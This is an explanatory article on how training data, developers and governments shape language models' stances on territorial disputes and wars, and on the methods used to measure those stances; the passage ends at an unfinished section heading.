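# Separating the influence of training data, developers and governments on language models' geopolitical stances

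## How a language model comes to take sides in a foreign dispute

Large language models are computer programs that generate text after learning from huge collections of it. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which many people now ask about wars, borders and rival claims to territory. The answers often favour one of the states involved. A stance is a measurable tendency to favour one state's position or conduct over another's in a dispute. It can vary with the model, the developer's country and the language of the question. A model may have picked up its stance from the text it learned from, its developer may have added it in later training, or a government may have pressed for it. These influences are hard to separate, mainly because governments act through both the text and the developers.

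China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim all of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea, and the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim parts of the area. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) use the islands as the opening example in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, a study of how models answer questions about disputed territories. They point out that a model asked who owns the islands may give different answers in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, whereas a person who spoke all three would probably give the same answer in each.

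The stance also depends on the model. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether China's position in the South China Sea disputes is justified. Only DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, sided with China. When they asked whether China was justified in building artificial islands, DeepSeek again sided with China, but so did a model from the French company Mistral.

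A single chatbot can give answers that seem to conflict. According to Nghiencuubiendong's *DeepSeek and the South China Sea* (2025), an article on a Vietnamese research site, DeepSeek called China's sovereignty "indisputable" when asked about Vietnam's sovereignty over the Paracels and Spratlys. At other times it answered similar questions with a plain list of the claimants and mentioned China's militarisation of the area. GMA Integrated News' *DeepSeek says PH has 'strongest legal claim' to WPS* reported an answer in favour of the Philippines on the West Philippine Sea, the part of the South China Sea inside the country's exclusive economic zone.

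That contrast may mean less than it seems to, because the Vietnamese question concerned islands and the Philippine one concerned waters. The 2016 arbitration ruling in The Hague, which went against China, dealt with rights at sea and left ownership of the islands open. Chance also plays a part. A model computes probabilities for what comes next, and the software usually picks from them at random, so the same question can produce different text on two tries.

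### Where a stance can enter

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model can learn a position on who owns the Spratly Islands this way, without explicit instruction. If most Chinese pages that mention the islands, under the name Nansha, describe them as Chinese territory, and most Vietnamese pages, under the name Trường Sa, describe them as Vietnamese, the model will tend to repeat each claim in the matching language. Alali and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the language of a prompt changed some of their models' answers.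 A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues text and is of little use as a conversational assistant.

The developer turns the base model into a chat model through post-training, which covers all training after the base model is built. It usually consists of practice on example answers, then training on ratings of which answers people prefer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that post-training rewrites the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and that the base model was never neutral because its training text already contained norms and omissions. The paper therefore rejects the common view of post-training as a removable layer of manners and censorship over a neutral core.

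Developers rarely publish what they ask for at this stage, but *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models built in the United Arab Emirates, includes some of it. The developers generated about 116,000 questions and answers on sensitive subjects, roughly 66,000 of them on regional ones, by prompting a language model with written instructions for each type of risk. For sovereignty disputes, they asked the model for balance and for peaceful, lawful solutions. They also told it to "Fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims", and to refuse where it could not follow the guidelines safely and accurately. For regional issues, the benchmark they used to check the finished models has a further criterion, that a response confirm "the country's narrative" and affirm its sovereign rights. An answer that meets this criterion leans towards the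 claims of whichever country the question concerns. A developer can therefore ask for balance in its instructions but test for something closer to loyalty in its benchmark, perhaps without noticing.

Most people use a chat model through a hosted service, in which the company places standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. These instructions can change the model's stance without changing its parameters. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 named the country in control of a disputed territory 21.6% more often when they asked in that country's language than when they asked in a rival claimant's. The difference fell to 10.2% when the system prompt had the model open its answer "As a UN peacekeeper", and rose to 33.8% when the model answered as a citizen of the claimant country.

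The *Jais 2* report includes a system prompt in Arabic and English, but the two versions differ. Only the Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural subjects, with short, general answers that name no parties or viewpoints. If a service loaded the version that matched the user's language, an outsider would see answers differ by language and might well attribute the difference to the training text rather than to the prompt.

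Filters act on what goes into a model and what comes out. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, reported in *What does DeepSeek say about the South China Sea?* (2025) that it asked DeepSeek's chatbot "What is the South China Sea?" The chatbot displayed an answer that mentioned the 2016 ruling against China's claims, then almost immediately replaced it with a suggestion to discuss something else. Reporters from DW, the German broadcaster, saw the same thing happen to an answer about Taiwan's status. Most likely, the model produced each answer and a separate program removed it. If so, the stance of the service differs from that of the model inside it.

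Other filters block questions before they reach the model. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study on Taiwan's sovereignty, some sensitive questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned only error codes, which suggests that a server had stopped them first. Such a block doesn't show how the model would have answered.

DeepSeek's R1 model is restricted both by filters in the company's app and by its own parameters. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters. Downloaded copies run without the app's filters but still produce refusals and official phrasing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how independent groups reduced the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case factual answers to the suppressed questions. Since retraining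 the parameters changed the behaviour, they must contain part of the censorship. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can run the same check on it.

The last entry point is text that the service fetches while it answers. Many chatbots search the web and give the model selected passages to write from. 404 Media's *A Question About Disputed South China Sea* examined an answer from Perplexity, an American search chatbot, about strategic interests in the region. The answer listed 20 sources, all American or British think tanks and government agencies, and mentioned freedom of navigation eight times in five paragraphs. The sources may not explain the slant, because 404 Media noted that the answer did not match them very well. Several stressed the danger of Chinese aggression against Taiwan, which the answer left out. The reporters suspected hidden instructions. Perplexity blamed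 a one-off bug for the repetitive text that followed the answer, but did not explain what the text was.

Larger tests leave the same uncertainty. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on false claims from China and found that the chatbots were more likely to repeat them in Mandarin than in English. It attributed the gap to the different information sources and systems behind the two languages. That explanation could refer to pages the chatbots had just retrieved or to pages the models had learned from years earlier.

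### Three causes and how they overlap

The influence of training data is the effect of the content of the text a model learned from, especially in pretraining, regardless of who wrote it. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds the model, has influence through its choices about which text to collect or discard, what the example answers look like, which answers to rate highly, and what instructions and filters to put around the finished product. A government has influence when its actions change the text or the developer's choices. Often this is the government of the home state, the country where the developer is based and regulated, but other governments can also have influence.

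Governments seldom change a model's parameters themselves, so they nearly always influence it through its developers or its training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a state's direct control over developers with a longer route through the media. A government that controls its country's newspapers and broadcasters fills the open web with its own wording, which is free to read and easy to copy, while censorship reduces the amount of criticism. Developers everywhere then collect text from the web. The Chinese government has no authority over an American company's training runs, but text that it scripted can still end up in them. Developers cannot solve this simply by excluding official sites, because only 12% of the documents that the researchers matched to Chinese state-coordinated media, the narrower class of text that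 the state scripts or curates, came from a known government or news site.

Governments can influence a model more directly through regulation. China, for example, requires AI services to filter content. A developer there can comply by training the model to avoid or repeat certain things, by adding filters to the service, or both. Compliance may also affect users the rules were not meant to protect. Analysts told Radio Free Asia that DeepSeek would follow Chinese regulations even abroad to keep its access to the Chinese market.

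Suppose a Chinese chat model describes the Spratly Islands as indisputably China's. The phrase may come from thousands of web pages that copied an official statement. The developer's staff may also have written it into an example answer, because they believe it or because they expect a regulator to ask. Since all of these can contribute to the same sentence, it makes more sense to ask how much the answer would change if the data, the developer or the government had been different than to ask which one was responsible.

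A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's geopolitical stances. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) used United Nations votes to place models and states on a common scale. The United States, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were built, was farther from both models than any other permanent member of the Security Council. Possible reasons suggested in the study include the prominence of humanitarian and multilateral principles in pretraining text, post-training that rewards kind answers, and a general reluctance to reject wording that an institution has already adopted. None of these requires any action by the American government. UN resolutions cover only part of foreign policy, so a model could be close to a state overall and still oppose it on a particular war.

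### The stage and the actor

A researcher who finds that a stance first appears in post-training needs further evidence to attribute it to the developer, because different actors can influence the same stage of training. A government can influence post-training by issuing a rule, and a developer can also influence pretraining by choosing the data.

A model's stance may even come from another company. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of censorship in DeepSeek, warns that firms building products on its freely available parameters can pass its restrictions on to their own customers without anyone noticing. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, has the same effect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from it. Those models learn the refusals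 during training by a later developer, who may not have wanted them.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and chat models from seven developers and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The title attributes the bias to people, but the comparison only identifies the stage of training at which it arises. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the bias was a deliberate target or a by-product of training for other goals, such as helpfulness or a sensible rate of refusals. Companies disclose too little about the steps of post-training for outsiders to separate their effects.

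Whether an influence is deliberate or incidental matters because the remedies differ. If a developer finds that training its model to be polite has also shifted the model's stance on the South China Sea, it can change the training, but it can't legally undo a shift that a government ordered.

The evidence on whether governments intend to influence language models is mixed. Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, because governments controlled the media to influence their citizens, and the models came later. In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, they wrote that they had no evidence of past attempts by governments to shape models' output, but every reason to expect such attempts in future. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*,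 quotes McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, who says that state-backed foreign propaganda outlets now often publish mainly to infect AI models with false claims. These views are compatible to some extent, since Sadeghi is describing outlets that target foreign audiences, while Waight and colleagues studied the much larger mass of text that governments produce or shape for people at home. A model's answer about the Spratlys could reflect either kind of text, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

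### What it means to attribute a stance

Attribution, in the strict sense, is the change in stance when one factor changes and the rest stay fixed. Write S(x, r) for a model's stance score, where x is the factor of interest and r stands for everything else. The effect of moving that factor from x₀ to x₁ is then

S(x₁, r) − S(x₀, r).

According to Waight and colleagues, the ideal test of training data's influence would be to alter the text that a large model learns from and measure how its answers change. They could not run it because companies keep the details of their training secret and training many large models from scratch costs too much. Researchers instead use designs that hold some factors fixed and let others vary.

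Asking a model the same question in different languages keeps its parameters, training text, developer and governing law the same, although a hosted service may also switch its instructions or retrieved documents with the language. Comparing models from different developers keeps little besides the question the same, since the training text, post-training and home state all change too. Training copies of one model on different texts keeps the starting parameters, training method and questions the same. Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it changes the training stage but keeps the pretraining text and developer the same. Comparing a developer's models from before and after a new legal rule keeps the developer and home state the same, but the developer has usually changed much else about its models in the meantime.

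Even a clean comparison can leave part of the effect that can't be attributed to any single factor. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese developer releases a base model and a chat model, and researchers ask both, in English and in Chinese, to choose between China's position and a rival's. They record a log-odds score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China's position divided by the probability of choosing the rival's. A score of zero means no preference, and a positive score favours China. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1, and a score of 2.5 to about 12 to 1.

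| Invented pro-China scores | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chat model | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Added by post-training | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Post-training adds 0.5 in English and 2.3 in Chinese. The difference-in-differences, meaning the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group, is

(2.5 − 0.2) − (0.5 − 0.0) = 1.8.

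Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. It appears only when a chat model is asked a question in Chinese. The score is 0.2 for Chinese questions without the post-training, and 0.5 for the chat model when the question isn't in Chinese.

The share of the final 2.5 attributed to post-training depends on whether it is applied before or after the language is switched. Starting from the base model in English, switching the language first adds 0.2, and post-training then adds 2.3, or 92% of the total. If post-training comes first, it adds only 0.5, or 20%, and switching the language then adds 2.0. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 56%, but the average splits the interaction equally between post-training and language, and nothing in the model corresponds to that split. For the same reason, no unique percentage of the stance can be assigned to "data" or to "developer".

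The 1.8 has more than one possible explanation. The developer may have used more partisan example answers in Chinese than in English. Or the base model may have already learned a bias from the Chinese pretraining text but rarely expressed it in this kind of test until post-training taught it to commit to an answer. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that, in their own results, they cannot fully separate post-training that installs a bias from post-training that makes an existing one measurable.

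They also ran the calculation on real models. For each of their seven pairs, they measured how much the chat model's pro-China score changed from English to Chinese prompts, then subtracted the same change in the base model. The average was 0.20, which they could not distinguish from zero (p = 0.66). The pairs varied widely, and their figures give about +2.0 for Mistral and −1.1 for Alibaba's Qwen, whose chat model already scored 2.91 in English and scored lower in Chinese. The Mistral figure is shaky because, in English, its chat model put only about 9% of its probability on the answers offered.

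## How a model's stance is measured

A stance score depends on how researchers ask the question and read the answer, as well as on the model. They can make a model choose between two countries, ask how far it agrees with opposing statements, swap the country names in an otherwise identical scenario, rate its free-form writing, or count its refusals and omissions. Each method picks up biases unrelated to geopolitics, such as a tendency to pick the first option on a list, which researchers have to cancel out or measure separately.

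### Forced choice between two countries

In a forced choice, researchers describe a dispute, list two countries as options A and B, and ask which of them acted more justifiably. With an open-weight model, they can measure how likely the reply is to begin with "A" or with "B", which shows whether the model has a slight preference or is nearly certain. Bladon and Bent used this method on their base and chat models, using 79 short scenarios with blanks for the country names. In one of them, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's home country blames a navigation error, and the other country calls the incursion deliberate.

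Models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so researchers ask every question twice, with the countries in both orders. Suppose that a country's answer has probability 0.7 against 0.2 for its rival when the country comes first, and 0.3 against 0.6 when it comes second. The log-odds scores are

ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 1.25 and ln(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69.

The average of the two log-odds, 0.28, estimates the stance and corresponds to odds of only about 1.3 to 1. Half the difference between them, 0.97, estimates the model's preference for the first position. Someone who asked only the first version would have reported a clear preference for the country, although most of that preference was for the first position.

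Even when the order is swapped, a model might pick China just because the name appears, whatever the question. Bladon and Bent therefore also asked which country acted less justifiably, because a model that really favours China should then pick the other country. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the preference reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations. They dropped a small DeepSeek model, partly because its base version gave nearly the same scores to both questions (a correlation of 0.91 across scenarios). Choosing scenarios by the models' answers could exaggerate the results, but every effect had the same direction under a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios.

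### When the reply does not begin with an answer

In the example above, the probabilities of the two answers add up to 0.9. This sum is the answer coverage, the share of a model's probability that falls on the answers offered. Bladon and Bent call it compliance. The log-odds score doesn't depend on it, since probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.0002 give the same 1.25 as 0.7 and 0.2. A score can look precise even when the model would almost never begin its reply with either answer.

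This happened with GLM 4, a chat model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which put almost all its probability on starting with a line break. Its answer coverage was about 0.00000003, which could easily be mistaken for a refusal. But when Bladon and Bent let the model write, all 15 of its replies were a line break followed by a letter in brackets. They corrected the score by prefilling, which means starting the reply with the line break themselves and then reading the probabilities of what came next. Coverage rose to between 0.91 and 0.99.

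Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, began its answers with an opening bracket about 40% of the time and otherwise mostly with words such as "Given" or "I". Its base model had a pro-China score of −0.47. Naive scoring gave the chat model −0.22, which suggested that post-training had moved Yi towards China by 0.25. When the researchers prefilled the bracket, the chat model scored −0.72, which meant post-training had moved it away from China by the same amount.

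The problem is common in other kinds of testing. In one experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. In 118 of 120 cases, one Qwen model was about to answer the quoted question instead. Scores calculated from the permitted forecasts still looked normal, but across three Qwen models they predicted the readers' success no better than chance. Prefilling the start of a forecast made the scores somewhat informative.

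Guo and colleagues treat a median coverage below 0.5 as a warning sign, but they also found scores with tiny coverage that still separated right answers from wrong ones, so low coverage does not prove that a score is useless. A score with high coverage can also be invalid. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a scorer would count as a vote for A.

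Reading the full reply avoids these errors and can change the result considerably. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a Gemma chat model scored 30.2% on a general knowledge test when the researchers used first-token probabilities and 50.8% when they used its written answers. Many territorial disputes are sensitive topics, and *My Answer is C* (2024) warns that first-token scores are especially unreliable on such topics, where models are likely to refuse to answer.

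### Agreement with paired statements

Researchers can also ask a model how strongly it agrees with a statement. Many chat models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so a single statement can make such a model look partisan. Researchers can address this by posing both a claim and its reverse, a method called balanced keying.

Suppose a model's agreement is 70 out of 100 with the claim that China's position in the South China Sea rests more on legitimate rights than on unlawful expansion, and 65 with the reverse claim. The difference is only 5 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the model has almost no stance. The 70 mostly reflects a tendency to agree with either claim rather than support for China.

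The South China Sea claim comes from *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which scored answers from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American). Mistral agreed with statements more than any other model, yet its stance score after balancing was 0.05, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Qwen's was −0.73, a clear lean towards China.

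Each model's "swing" is half the difference between its scores on the original and reversed claims. It was 0.22 for both models, which probably understates Mistral's tendency to agree with claims. Four of the seven original claims favoured the United States and three favoured China, so the effect of constant agreement mostly cancels out when the topics are combined to calculate the swing. The stance estimates do not have this problem.

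Pairing a statement with its reversal can reveal a habit of agreeing only if the two contradict each other. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) used ten pairs of pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, the first statement assigns substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion, and the second to Russia's foreign policy. Someone could agree with both without contradiction, so high agreement with each would not prove a habit of agreeing. Even with a strict reversal, a tendency to agree only with one side's claims would look identical to a real stance, as Guey and colleagues acknowledge.

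A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the study offered no neutral option and scored both refusals and balanced replies as zero. ByteDance's Seed model gave such replies more than half the time, and its lean towards China strengthened to −1.70 when the researchers counted only the questions it answered.

### Matched scenarios with the names swapped

A model can treat two countries unequally without endorsing either, for instance by calling an attack an invasion when one country commits it and a security operation when the other does. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested for this with 61 scenario templates about violations of international law. In one, a country's armed forces bomb an apartment building in 2028 to hit one suspected militant, and kill 106 civilians from another country. The researchers made Russia the attacker and Ukraine the victim, then swapped the names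 and kept everything else the same. The model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case.

The researchers gave each of seven open-weight models 800 pairs of prompts, for a total of 5,600. For each model, 600 of the prompt pairs were about 16 pairs of countries in conflict or political tension. The other 200 were about 16 control pairs, half of them real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and half of them invented. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers to each prompt pair on five dimensions: loaded wording, the apparent seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, the legal standards applied and the assignment of blame. Each dimension contributed up to 3 points, so totals could range from 0, for equal treatment, to 15. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the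 results.

| Model | Disputed pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Rejected the scenario's premise for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
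| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

All seven models treated disputed pairs less evenly than control pairs. The difference between disputed and control pairs matters more than the totals, because two long answers always vary somewhat. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of a prompt and kept the same countries, the answers to disputed scenarios still differed by 2.54 points on average, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two-thirds of the 3.78 points therefore had nothing to do with the countries. The increase from control to disputed pairs was largest for the answers' wording, followed by blame and seriousness.

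Much of the Qwen models' unevenness came from answers that disputed the scenario for only one country. In one scenario, Yemen bombed a Saudi building, and the larger Qwen model's answer included an objection that Yemen's forces could not drop such a bomb. Its answer contained no objection when Saudi Arabia was the attacker. Such a correction may be accurate, but it still treats the two countries differently. An instruction to accept the stated facts reduced the smaller Qwen model's score by about one point. Both Qwen models were also much less even on scenarios involving China than on other disputes, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, while no other model's gap exceeded 0.55.

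The total measures how unevenly a model treats two countries but not which one it favours. To determine that, the researchers used the judge's record of which country came out better. Across all seven models combined, Ukraine came out ahead of Russia in 86% of the comparisons with a clear direction, and the United States came out ahead of China in 76%. The judge may have contributed to these imbalances. When the researchers hid the countries' names from it in a smaller sample, the share favouring the United States over China fell from 79% to 54%. They could not tell whether the names had triggered the judge's own bias or helped it apply relevant knowledge.

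### Open answers and their judges

Open answers are closest to what people see when they use a chatbot, but a person or another model has to judge what stance each one takes. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *WorldPOLL*, a benchmark of 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Models chose a label for their own stance on each post, wrote a reply to it and wrote a comment to go with it. A larger Gemma model then classified the replies and comments by stance. People who checked a sample found the Gemma model's label correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

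The methods often disagreed. In a closer look at one Gemma model, the researchers kept only the posts for which it gave consistent answers to differently worded multiple-choice questions. Even then, the multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment all took the same stance in 48.9% of cases. When people examined 30 of the disagreements, they found few mistakes by the judge. More often, the model had expressed a weak or qualified view or had responded to a side issue in the post.

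Researchers usually check a model judge against human raters. In *Poli-Bias*, two people scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the scores given by Claude, the judge. Their agreement with each other was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. Half the pairs were deliberately chosen as hard cases. On the other half, chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave every model a total 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but ranked the models almost identically. Model judges are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

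Judges may also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families, including Llama, choose between answers to general prompts. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, so the two studies disagree about Llama. The order of the answers had a much larger effect in *Who Judges Matters*, where swapping them reversed 55.4% of the verdicts.

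Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce judge models' preference for their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of that preference. Awuni and colleagues suggest this is because judges find text from their own model family easier to predict. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

None of these three studies concerned geopolitics, so the size of the effect on geopolitical questions is uncertain. Abboud and colleagues avoided the problem by testing no models from Claude's developer. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, as their judge. This probably did little harm, because fewer than 8% of the answers needed a judge and a second judge, a Chinese-made model, agreed with it on 97.9% of them.

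### Refusals and omissions

Refusals are fairly easy to count. Abboud and colleagues searched the start of each answer for typical phrases, and the results matched the judge's labels 96.5% of the time. But the count means little unless it is compared between versions of a scenario or between topics. GPT-OSS-120B refused about a fifth of the disputed prompts, but it usually refused both versions of a scenario, which partly explains why it had the lowest total in the table. By contrast, the Seed model in Guey and colleagues' study stayed neutral in 79% of its answers about the South China Sea but only 27% of those about tariffs.

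Omissions are harder to find, because researchers first need to know what an answer should have contained. A matched scenario gives them something to compare with. One *Poli-Bias* prompt asked Mistral's model to classify the forced recruitment of 3,500 children. The answer included a section on genocide when, in the prompt, Azerbaijan had taken Armenian children, but did not mention genocide when the roles were reversed.

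### Wording, translation and free answers

Small changes in wording can alter a score, so researchers repeat their questions in several forms. Bladon and Bent tried three other phrasings on Qwen and Mistral. The direction of the preference never changed, but its size varied by up to about 30%. Guey and colleagues put each statement between opening and closing lines drawn at random from 100 combinations.

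Translation can also make a sentence stronger or more official. Guey and colleagues had their statements translated into Mandarin and back, and people resolved the discrepancies. This method catches changes in meaning better than changes in tone. Bladon and Bent used Claude to translate their scenarios into French and Chinese, and they warn that the way it translates could distort comparisons between languages.

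A model's forced choice may also differ from the answer it gives when it can explain itself. Bladon and Bent asked their seven chat models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, then measured the log-odds again at the point of choice. Six of the seven models' scores kept the same direction, but their sizes changed a great deal. Qwen's pro-China score fell from 2.91 to 0.84, while Gemma's moved from −1.01 to −4.65.

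Qwen's written answers showed almost no preference between countries, because it tended to choose option B whichever country was listed there and wrote reasons to support that choice. A user who saw only those answers would hardly have noticed the preference shown by its probabilities.

Research on other subjects gives no simple rule for predicting results in one answer format from results in another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites studies in which forced choices weakened the measured effects, others in which they strengthened them, and one in which the formats roughly agreed. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model was the most biased on closed questions but the least biased on open ones. A stance that appears in several formats is therefore better evidence than a large score in one.

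### Why base models are harder to question

A base model may follow a question with another question or the rest of a news article, and it has not been trained when to refuse. This makes open answers and refusal counts hard to use, so researchers rely mainly on probabilities.

Base models' answer probabilities can be difficult to interpret too. In Bladon and Bent's test, Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answers. The other six base models put at least 99% on them, but a model that scored near zero could still have a preference. To choose a letter, a model has to connect it with a country and weigh the two countries' conduct, and base models have had far less practice at such tasks than chat models.

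Base and chat models also receive different prompts. Bladon and Bent gave only the chat models a sentence acknowledging valid views on both sides, to discourage refusals. Using the same prompt for base and chat models changed the measured effect of post-training by only about 0.3 for Qwen and Mistral.

Neutral answers cause another mismatch. Osman and colleagues found that a Gemma base model chose "neutral" or a similar option 3.1% of the time, while its chat version did so 22.1% of the time. The chat version seemed much less consistent across wordings than the base model, but almost all of that difference disappeared when they excluded neutral and unsure answers.

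Cloze scoring suits base models better because it only requires them to continue a text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers attach each possible answer to the question separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. The prompt doesn't list the options, so their order cannot affect the result. A common country name may still score higher than a rare one for reasons unrelated to the dispute, but researchers can correct for this by subtracting each answer's log-probability without the question.

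## Asking one model the same question in different languages

Researchers can ask one model the same question in several languages without knowing how its developer built it. A model answering in Chinese probably relies more on the Chinese text it learned from. Since the model and its developer stay the same, the language of the question can serve as a stand-in for part of the training text.

Asking one model the same question in different languages directly measures the effect of language, but researchers have to infer the effect of the training text because switching languages can change other things. Translation may alter the question, the developer may have done more post-training in one language than in another, and the model may adapt its answer to the user's probable nationality.

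### Disputed territories

Li and colleagues built an early test of this kind, BorderLines, in 2023. It contains 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. The questions ask which country a territory belongs to, in English and in the main languages of the countries that claim it, with 49 languages in all. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and the open-weight BLOOM family, all now several generations old.

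GPT-4 was more likely to name the country in control when asked in that country's language. When asked about Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. The Russian answer added that most of the world recognises Crimea as Ukrainian, and the Ukrainian answer added that the annexation was illegal. GPT-4 had evidently learned about Ukraine's legal claim in both languages, but gave it more weight when answering in Ukrainian.

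The language of the question did not always change the answer. GPT-4 assigned Taiwan to the Republic of China, the government in Taipei, whether asked in the script used in Taiwan or the one used on the mainland. It also assigned the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria, to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. But the Golan answers differed when the researchers told the model to consider the population's religion and language first. In Hebrew it described a Jewish, Hebrew-speaking territory and chose Israel, and in Arabic it described a Muslim, Arabic-speaking one and chose Syria. The actual population is about half Israeli and half Arab, and most of the Arabs are Druze.

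### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin ran a much wider test in September 2026 on three current models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model rated its agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, ten times per statement in each of 112 languages. That makes 3 × 112 × 20 × 10 = 67,200 responses. For each language, Chupilkin then calculated

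balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements.

The balance can run from −100 to 100, and a negative number favours Ukraine.

| Language | Balance, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian. The gap of 25.52 points between Ukrainian and Russian answers is what one would expect if each side's text favoured its own cause. But the answers most favourable to Russia were not in Russian, so the two sides' own media can't explain the whole pattern.

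Sango was at the far end of the range. Chupilkin notes that the Central African Republic has military ties with Russia. The models may also understand Sango poorly. A model that barely understands the statements may give middling ratings to both sides, which would move the balance towards zero and make the language look relatively pro-Russian. All three models returned valid scores for every statement in all 112 languages, but this doesn't prove that they understood the statements.

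Chupilkin scored each country by the average balance of its official languages. These scores correlated with three independent measures of how countries view the war. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

| Measure compared with the pro-Russian balance | Countries | Correlation | Shared variation |
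|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable views of Russia in a 2024 Pew survey | 35 | 0.569 | 32% |
| Abstentions and votes against six UN resolutions on the war | 183 | 0.384 | 15% |
| Aid to Ukraine as a share of the economy | 41 | −0.707 | 50% |

In countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers, the public tended to like Russia more and the government tended to give Ukraine less support. These relationships appeared in all three models. They also held when any one of the ten topics was excluded, and when all countries that use English, French or Spanish were excluded.

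The correlations are less precise than they appear. The published margin of error for the Pew comparison, 0.441 to 0.623, allows for chance variation in the statements and responses but treats the 35 countries as fixed. A standard calculation that treats the countries as a random sample gives a wider range, about 0.29 to 0.76. Countries that share a language are also not independent cases, although the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages.

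The correlations also don't establish a cause. Where most people like Russia, ordinary writers will write about it more favorably, whether or not a government interferes. European countries tend to give more aid to Ukraine, and their languages tend to have more text online, which could affect how well the models understand the statements. Chupilkin suggests wartime propaganda may have spread into training text in many languages, but did not trace any propaganda to that text.

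### Answers about a country's own government

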